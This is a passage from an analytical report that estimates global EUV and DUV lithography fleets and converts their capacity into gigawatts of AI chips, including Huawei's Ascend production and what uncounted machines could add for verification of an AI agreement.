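| 5 nm and 4 nm-class logic | 200,000 | 14 | 34 million |
| 3 nm-class and finer logic | 300,000 | 20 | 72 million |
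| DRAM made with EUV | 1,000,000 | 5 | 60 million |
| Research and test wafers | – | – | 17 million |
| **Total** | | | **about 182 million** |

The average rated speed of the fleet has risen to roughly 170 wafers an hour, judging by the models ASML has sold. What that means for the number of machines depends on how much of the rated speed fabs achieve:

| Assumption about speed | Exposures per machine per calendar hour | Machines needed |
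|---|---|---|
| Full rated speed, 90% uptime | 153 | 136 |
| 75 wafers an hour, 90% uptime | 68 | 308 |
| Same share of rated speed as in 2022 (36%) | 61 | 340 |

The third row is the best basis for comparison because it uses measured output from the whole fleet. It leaves out machines in their first six months, so the matching sales-based count is the one for the end of March 2026, about 330 machines. The two counts differ by 3%.

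The inputs are too uncertain to expect such a close match. If DRAM wafers averaged seven EUV exposures instead of five, the requirement would rise by about 50 machines. Fabs may also be running their machines harder than in 2022 because demand is stronger, which would lower the requirement. The range of 210 to 520 machines allows for a 25% error in the number of exposures and an actual speed of 50 to 75 exposures per calendar hour.

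The check is also not fully independent of ASML's records, because the 36% comes from dividing exposures by machines shipped. In effect, it tests whether the present count is consistent with the count and output of 2022.

The capacity check also helps to judge other published totals. If the world had only 200 EUV machines, each would have to average 104 exposures an hour all year, not far below the best weekly average ASML had reported by 2023. That is very unlikely for a fleet that includes many older machines. A fleet of 280 would have to average 74 an hour, which is high but possible, so rejecting that figure still depends on sales data.

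The blog Live in the Future starts from 280 machines but overestimates their capacity. It assumes each one exposes 200 wafers an hour for 7,000 hours a year, which gives 1.4 million exposures per machine and 392 million worldwide. Each machine would have to average over 3,800 wafers a day. Newer models are faster than the one that set the 2022 record, but a fleet average so far above that record is implausible. The blog then divides by 13 exposures per wafer to get 30 million advanced wafers a year, which is probably several times what these machines could finish.

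### A 7 nm fab without EUV

The same formula works for immersion machines, although there is less evidence about their real speed. Tom's Hardware gives a rated speed of 295 wafers an hour for the NXT:2100i. If a fab achieves half of that speed with 95% uptime, each machine makes about 1.23 million exposures a year.

A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month and patterns each wafer's fine layers with 34 DUV exposures needs 20.4 million exposures a year, which requires 17 immersion machines. With EUV, those layers would take nine exposures per wafer, so the fab would need about nine EUV machines running at 75 wafers an hour. Using DUV instead of EUV takes nearly four times as many exposures but less than twice as many machines, because immersion machines are faster.

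The figure of 17 is rough. It would be lower if some of the 34 patterning steps are not scanner passes, and it excludes the immersion machines the fab would need for its less demanding layers.

This calculation cannot confirm the immersion count the way the EUV calculation supports the EUV count. At the same rate, SMIC's estimated 105 immersion machines could expose the fine layers of more than 300,000 7 nm wafers a month. A large gap between that figure and SMIC's 7 nm output would not prove the count wrong, because SMIC also uses immersion machines to make 28 nm-class and other chips, and some of the machines may be new or in storage.

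The result matters more for detecting hidden production. China's immersion fleet is estimated at 410 scanners but could plausibly be as large as 500. The extra 90 would be enough for the fine layers in five fabs of this size.

### Upgrades change what a machine can do

Upgrades can quickly make a fleet count out of date as a measure of capacity. ASML first planned the NXE:3800E at 195 wafers an hour, with upgrades to 220. Upgrading eight machines adds about as much capacity as buying a ninth at the original speed. By mid-2025 ASML had completed most of these upgrades in customers' fabs, according to AllMind's *ASML Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

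Upgrades also make older machines faster. ASML's 2023 roadmap lists upgrade packages at 137, 145 and 160 wafers an hour, apparently for two early models that started at 112 and 135. Maas and colleagues report that an NXE:3600D with a more reflective collector reached 185 wafers an hour, 16% above its rated speed. Live in the Future claims that retrofits could raise that model's throughput by 30% to 40%, but gives no source.

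ASML is also shifting production from slower models to faster ones. In 2025 it expected customers to add about 30% more EUV capacity than in 2024 with about the same number of machines. For 2027 it plans to build 30% more machines than in 2026, which Dassen said would add about 45% more wafer capacity because ASML will have almost stopped making the NXE:3600D.

Between the end of 2022 and September 2026, the number of standard production EUV machines ASML had delivered rose 93%, from 181 to about 350. Their combined rated capacity rose about 135%, based on an estimated increase in average speed from 140 to 170 wafers an hour. Someone who counted only machines would miss almost a third of this growth.

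Declarations under an AI agreement would therefore need to include each machine's model and current configuration as well as its location. Dassen said in an interview transcribed by AllMind (2026) that many upgrades are now mainly software and take little machine time, so inspectors could not rely on seeing new hardware arrive. Exposure logs would be even better, since they would record what each machine had done.

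Under current rules, ASML may not raise the throughput of the machines it services in China by more than 1%, according to Tom's Hardware. If Chinese fabs do not make up the difference with their own upgrades, immersion machines in China will gradually fall behind the same models elsewhere, and the same number of machines will represent less capacity in China.

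## How much AI chip output each class of machine supports

A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin AI processors takes about 2 million EUV exposures to make, or a year of output from three or four EUV machines. It also takes roughly 10 million DUV exposures, most of them on memory wafers. AI processors used about a tenth of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2025, and AI chips probably account for about a quarter of EUV exposures in 2026. Chinese fabs make weaker AI chips without EUV, and a memory shortage currently limits their output more than a scanner shortage does.

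A gigawatt of chips is enough chips to fill a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, including power for cooling and networking. AI companies plan in gigawatts, so this unit links the number of machines to the data centres they can supply.

### Which classes a fab can replace

A fab may depend completely on a class of machine even if AI chips use very little of that class's capacity. KrF and i-line machines are the easiest to replace, because a higher-resolution machine can usually print a coarse pattern. A fab that ran short of them could print their layers on immersion machines, using different resists and at a higher cost per exposure.

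EUV is harder to replace, but fabs can make AI chips without it. TSMC needs EUV for its 5 nm and 3 nm processes, and *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that all the main families of AI processor are moving to 3 nm in 2026. SMIC makes AI processors for Huawei with immersion machines alone, and CXMT makes DRAM the same way.

Every AI chipmaker so far has used immersion machines. SemiAnalysis calculates that dry ArF machines could replace them, but no AI chipmaker has done this. Even a country with EUV machines would struggle without immersion machines, because DUV machines still print most of the patterns on a 3 nm wafer.

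### EUV machines per gigawatt

In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (March 2026), Dylan Patel estimated how many EUV machines a gigawatt of Rubin chips requires. He gave the number of wafers of each type, 20 EUV exposures per 3 nm wafer, and a total of about 2 million exposures. The table adds the remaining figures, using 14 exposures per 5 nm wafer.

| Wafer type | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV exposures per wafer | EUV exposures per gigawatt |
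|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.10 million |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | 14 | 0.08 million |
| DRAM | 170,000 | 4.8 (implied) | 0.82 million |
| **Total** | | | **2.0 million** |

The implied 4.8 exposures per DRAM wafer is a good sign, because it is close to ASML's figure of about five.

Patel assumed that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and is available 90% of the time, which makes 591,000 exposures a year. At that rate, 2 million exposures a year require 3.4 machines, which he rounded up to 3.5. At a rated speed of 160 wafers an hour, they require 1.6 machines, but busy machines have run closer to 75 wafers an hour in practice.

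The number of wafers is harder to check. Chiam and colleagues, who also work at SemiAnalysis, calculated that a quarter of the 437,000 3 nm wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 could make about 0.7 million Rubin processors instead. At that rate of 6.4 processors per wafer, 55,000 wafers would make about 350,000 processors, which leaves 2.8 kW of the gigawatt for each. This is plausible for a large AI system, but both estimates come from the same firm, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the wafer count is right.

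Data from the research group Epoch AI point to fewer wafers per gigawatt than Patel's figure of 55,000. Epoch AI's *Methodology* implies that Nvidia used about 283,000 advanced logic wafers in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI processors that year, or about 16 per wafer. At that rate, a gigawatt would take 22,000 3 nm wafers. Rubin may use more silicon per processor because it adds separate chips for input and output, but the larger reason for the gap is probably that Patel's figure covers more than the processors. Chiam and colleagues note that the central processors and network switches in a Rubin system also use 3 nm wafers.

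| Assumption | EUV exposures per gigawatt | Machines for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's inputs | 2.0 million | 3.4 |
| Average speed of the whole fleet (61 exposures per calendar hour) | 2.0 million | 3.7 |
| 160 wafers an hour | 2.0 million | 1.6 |
| 22,000 wafers of 3 nm | 1.3 million | 2.3 |
| 10 EUV exposures per DRAM wafer | 2.9 million | 4.9 |

The last row is more a forecast for 2030 than a measure of uncertainty in today's figure. It uses the top of ASML's range for that year, when memory may need more EUV capacity than logic. Most of these cases fall between two and five machines per gigawatt.

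At 3.4 machines per gigawatt, the world's roughly 360 EUV machines could make about 106 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. Patel did the same calculation for 2030, with 700 machines, and got 200 gigawatts. Both figures are upper limits, because chips for phones, laptops and ordinary servers also need EUV.

### DUV exposures, memory and packaging

Patel estimates that a 3 nm wafer has about 70 patterns. Of these, 20 are EUV and the other 50 are DUV, so the 3 nm wafers for one gigawatt need 2.75 million DUV exposures.

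Tom's Hardware reports that most patterning steps on a 3 nm chip run on immersion machines. If "most" means more than half, immersion handles at least 36 of the 70 steps, which leaves at most 14 for dry ArF, KrF and i-line together. But the remark was general, and the true immersion count could be lower. No public source divides the rest among the three older classes.

Memory needs far more DUV exposures than logic because it takes three times as many wafers. Chipmakers do not publish how many DUV patterns a DRAM wafer has, so this estimate assumes 40, half of them on immersion machines. With 30 patterns instead, the total for a gigawatt would be about 9 million exposures, and with 50 it would be about 12 million.

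| Part of the system | Wafers per gigawatt | DUV exposures | Of which immersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 2.75 million | 2.0 million |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | 0.4 million | 0.3 million |
| DRAM | 170,000 | 6.8 million | 3.4 million |
| Base dies for memory stacks | 5,600 | 0.3 million | 0.2 million |
| Packaging wafers | 29,000 | 0.3 million | – |
| **Total** | | **10.5 million** | **5.9 million** |

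Much of the DRAM goes into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chiam and colleagues report that the newest kind, HBM4, uses nearly four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. Each Rubin processor has 288 GB of HBM4, and each Vera central processor, which serves two Rubins, has 1,536 GB of ordinary DRAM. If Patel's 170,000 wafers cover both HBM and ordinary DRAM, about 60% are for HBM, and each HBM wafer yields roughly 1,000 GB.

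Every HBM stack also has a base die, a logic chip at the bottom that controls the memory above it. With eight stacks per processor, as in Nvidia's previous generation, a gigawatt needs 2.8 million base dies. Epoch AI gives the size of a stack as 11 by 11 mm, so about 500 base dies fit on a wafer, and a gigawatt needs 5,600 wafers. That is close to Patel's 6,000 wafers of 5 nm, whose purpose he did not explain. If those wafers are for base dies, the table counts them twice, but the error is only 3% of the DUV total.

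Packaging adds little to the demand for lithography. TSMC mounts the processor and its memory on a layer of fine wiring, a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, according to Epoch AI, or one for every 12 processors it sold. At that rate, a gigawatt of Rubin processors needs 29,000 wafers. The table uses an assumed ten coarse exposures per wafer.

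Producing a gigawatt of AI chips a year takes about five immersion machines, at about 1.23 million exposures a year each. It also takes about five older machines, if each makes a million exposures a year. The world has about 1,730 immersion machines and 10,000 older ones, enough for several hundred gigawatts a year. Outside China, EUV machines would therefore limit AI chip output long before DUV machines did.

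### AI's share of advanced wafers

Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's advanced chip production goes to four American designers of AI processors (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon). It adds unsold stock to the number of processors sold, then shifts the total back ten weeks to when TSMC finished the wafers. It converts processors to wafers using each chip's size and yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work).

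To estimate the world's wafer supply, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated wafer price, with central values of $20,000 for 3 nm and $17,500 for 5 nm. It assumes TSMC has 90% of world capacity.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World supply of 3 nm wafers | 0.79 million | 1.42 million |
| World supply of 5 nm wafers | 1.70 million | 2.41 million |
| Share used by the four designers | 7.1% | about 10% |
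| Wafers used by the four designers | 177,000 | 383,000 |
| Their share of HBM, by value | about 66% | about 90% |

The wafer counts in the fourth row are Epoch AI's shares multiplied by its supply figures. They agree with its separate estimate that the four designers spent $7 billion on logic wafers in 2025, enough to buy 350,000 to 400,000 wafers. Using its own data, SemiAnalysis estimated 1.19 million 3 nm wafers for TSMC in 2025, slightly fewer than Epoch AI's 1.28 million.

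Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts this share at about 11% for 2024 and 2025, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate puts it at about 12% for 2025. The 12% and the 10% describe almost the same number of wafers, but the earlier estimate assumed a 16-week lag, so it compared the year's AI chips with an earlier and smaller world supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers.

HBM has few uses outside AI, and the four designers' share of it reached 97% in the fourth quarter of 2025. They also used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity that year. The designers could outbid phone makers for logic wafers, but other buyers had little HBM or CoWoS capacity for them to take. A shortage of memory or packaging was therefore more likely to hold up AI chips in 2025 than a shortage of EUV machines for logic.

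All these shares are somewhat too low for AI as a whole, because the data leave out some AI chips. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and Cambricon among the designers it does not track, and the data also exclude the central processors and network chips in AI data centres. The data are also getting old. In late November 2026 the series still ended with the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

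The share has risen sharply since then. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These forecasts cannot be compared directly with Epoch AI's 10% because they include central processors and network chips and cover only 3 nm, the process AI designers are moving to.

Even so, the growth in wafers is large. TSMC's 3 nm capacity was 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). Just under 60% of a year's output at that rate is about 1.2 million wafers, three times as many as the four designers used across both processes in 2025. By Patel's figures, those wafers would make about 22 gigawatts of Rubin chips. He expected American data centres to add roughly 20 gigawatts in 2026.

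### AI's share of EUV exposures

The energy-data company Enverus has published the only direct estimate of how much EUV work goes to AI. Its analysts put AI's share at 20–25% of EUV exposures in 2025, rising to about 30% by 2030 (Haubert 2026, *The Binding Constraint*). The public announcement gives the percentages but not the calculation behind them.

Epoch AI's data suggest a lower figure for 2025. The 383,000 logic wafers would need 5 to 8 million EUV exposures. The four designers also bought about $31.5 billion of HBM, or 2.1 billion GB at $15 per GB. At 1,000 GB and five EUV exposures per wafer, that memory adds about 10 million exposures. The EUV fleet probably made about 140 million exposures in 2025, if it ran at the same share of its rated speed as in 2022. AI processors and their memory would then account for 11–13% of those exposures.

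Enverus refers to the whole "AI ecosystem", which may include the central processors, network chips and ordinary server memory that the lower figure omits. These could explain part of the gap, but to explain all of it they would have to use nearly as much EUV capacity as the AI processors and HBM together.

Enverus's 2030 forecast is harder to accept. Its base case is 25 gigawatts of AI chips that year, which would need 50 million EUV exposures at Patel's rate. If that were 30% of the world total, the total would be 167 million, less than the about 182 million that fabs probably need in 2026, even though the fleet should roughly double by 2030. Either Enverus counts more than twice as many exposures per gigawatt as Patel, or it expects much slower growth in EUV capacity than ASML's plans imply.

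A range of 20–30% is reasonable for AI's share of the world's EUV exposures in 2026, close to Enverus's range for the previous year. The 1.2 million 3 nm wafers for AI need about 24 million exposures. The memory figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that customers want about 4.3 billion GB of HBM this year, which would take another 22 million exposures. Together, these make up 25% of the world total. Nvidia's previous generation, still in production on the 5 nm family, adds a few percentage points, while memory makers that use less EUV than average would reduce the share. Multiplying Patel's 20 gigawatts by 2 million exposures per gigawatt gives a share of 22%.

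This leaves at least 70% of EUV capacity making other chips. If AI companies kept outbidding phone and laptop makers, those makers would lose their supply first. An agreement that limited AI chips would have to account for fabs switching from phone chips to AI chips, which they could do without adding or moving any machines.

### AI chips made without EUV

Huawei designs the Ascend series, the main AI processors that Chinese fabs make without EUV. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 of them in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. It expresses their total rated computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors (released in 2022) that would match it.

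| | Huawei, 2026 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |
| Transistors per square millimetre, best process | 113 million | 224 million |

TSMC made some of the silicon in Huawei's Ascend chips, so counting every Ascend as SMIC's output would overstate SMIC's production, especially for 2024 and 2025. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies (individual pieces of silicon) from TSMC, in breach of export controls. Each 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, contains two dies.

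Low yields raise the number of wafers that SMIC needs. The Chinese designer Cambricon gets one usable AI chip in five from SMIC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Yield falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei shrank its dies from about 665 mm² in the 910C to about 400 mm² in this year's Ascend 950. If a fifth of the larger dies work, 38% of the smaller ones would work at the same defect density.

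Those yields give a rough wafer count for 2026:

| Chip | Chips | Dies needed | Good dies per wafer | Wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 1.07 million | 2.14 million | 52 | 41,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.43 million | 0.86 million | 15 | 56,000 |
| **Total** | **1.5 million** | **3.0 million** | | **97,000** |

That is about 8,000 wafers a month, or fewer if TSMC's old dies go into some of the 910Cs. It would be 4,500 a month if both chips had yields of 50%, and 11,000 if both had yields of 20%.

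Patel and colleagues write that SMIC could make millions of Ascend dies per month from at most 20,000 wafers a month. "Per month" must be a mistake, because a wafer has room for only about 77 of the 665 mm² dies, so 20,000 wafers with no defective dies would yield about 1.5 million. A realistic output is millions of dies per year.

Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ widely. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put its capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Nikkei's sources put the total for all of China at fewer than 20,000 in February 2026, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Nikkei's figure is for output and SemiAnalysis's are for capacity, which may explain some of the difference but probably not all of it. Other firms add little so far. According to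 heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong is expected to make several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026.

Even Nikkei's lower figure is about twice what the Ascend chips need, so the disagreement hardly affects the estimate of Huawei's output. It has more effect on estimates of what China could make if it had enough memory.

The Ascend chips also need few immersion machines. If coarser layers raise the immersion total for a 7 nm wafer from 34 exposures to 60, then 8,000 wafers a month require about 5.8 million exposures a year, which would take five machines. SMIC's newest process is denser than ordinary 7 nm and may need more exposures, but even twice as many would require only about ten of SMIC's estimated 105 machines.

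China's reported targets would change this. According to Nikkei, the country aims for 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, and some sources describe a further 500,000 by 2030. At 60 exposures per wafer, the near-term target needs about 60 immersion machines, which China already has. The full 600,000 would need about 350 of China's roughly 410 immersion machines, leaving few for memory and older chips. The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production* describes a more modest plan for 2026.

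Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the tightest limit on Huawei's production, as do Patel and colleagues. CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC, can supply enough for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI estimates for 2026. Most of the others rely on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, or on slower memory. In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the shortage to cut Ascend output to about 300,000 in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate is five times higher, mainly because Huawei designed a version of the 950 that does not use HBM and plans to ship 750,000 of them. This version has less than half the memory bandwidth of the HBM version.

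Measuring output in H100-equivalents also overstates the performance of chips made without EUV. Large AI models run on many processors at once, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. Patel argues that a less dense process therefore reduces performance more than a comparison of single chips suggests, because the same work is split across more chips. Huawei connects more chips in each system to compensate, but Epoch AI finds too little evidence from real workloads to tell how well this works.

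### What one uncounted machine could produce

No single scanner can make a chip, so its output here means what it would add to a fab that had everything else.

One EUV machine makes about 591,000 exposures a year at Patel's speed, which supports 0.3 gigawatts of Rubin chips, or about 100,000 processors with their memory. At the average computing power of the processors Nvidia is making in 2026, these equal about 400,000 H100s, nearly half of Huawei's output this year. A fab that bought its memory elsewhere could use the machine only for logic and make enough for about 0.5 gigawatts. Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt data centre at roughly $50 billion, so the chips from one EUV machine could fill $15 billion to $25 billion worth of data centre each year.

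One immersion machine could expose about 20,000 7 nm wafers a year, at 60 exposures each. At a yield of 38%, those wafers would supply the dies for about 530,000 Ascend 950s, equal to about 270,000 H100s. Chinese manufacturers can supply enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for less than half of those chips this year, so an extra immersion machine would currently add little to China's AI output, though it would add a great deal if the memory shortage eased.

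| Class | Needed for AI chips? | Machines per gigawatt of Rubin | AI's share of the class's work, 2026 | One extra machine for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High NA EUV | No | 0 | Almost none | Up to two standard EUV machines' work on some layers |
| EUV | For 3 nm and 5 nm chips, not for 7 nm | 3.4 | 20–30% | 0.3 gigawatts with memory, 0.5 without |
| ArF immersion | Yes, in all current production | About 5 | About 6% | Logic for 530,000 Ascend 950s |
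| Dry ArF, KrF, i-line | Replaceable by immersion | About 5 | 1–2% | Nothing, unless the fab is short of them |

The DUV shares are much less certain than the EUV share. They are based on an assumed 20 gigawatts of AI chips in 2026, and they compare the exposures those chips would need with the fleet's capacity, because nobody publishes its actual output.

At these rates, errors in the machine counts greatly change the estimates of chip output. Twenty uncounted EUV machines, about the margin of error on the world total, could support 6 gigawatts of AI chips a year. A hundred uncounted immersion machines, the margin of error for ASML's immersion fleet, could in principle expose the logic for 53 million Ascend 950s. Those chips would have more rated computing power than everything Nvidia will make in 2026. With 96 GB of HBM each, they would need about 5 billion GB, more than this year's worldwide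 demand for HBM. Inspectors who could not find every immersion machine might therefore learn more by tracking HBM, unless the hidden fab's operators settled for slower memory, as Huawei has.
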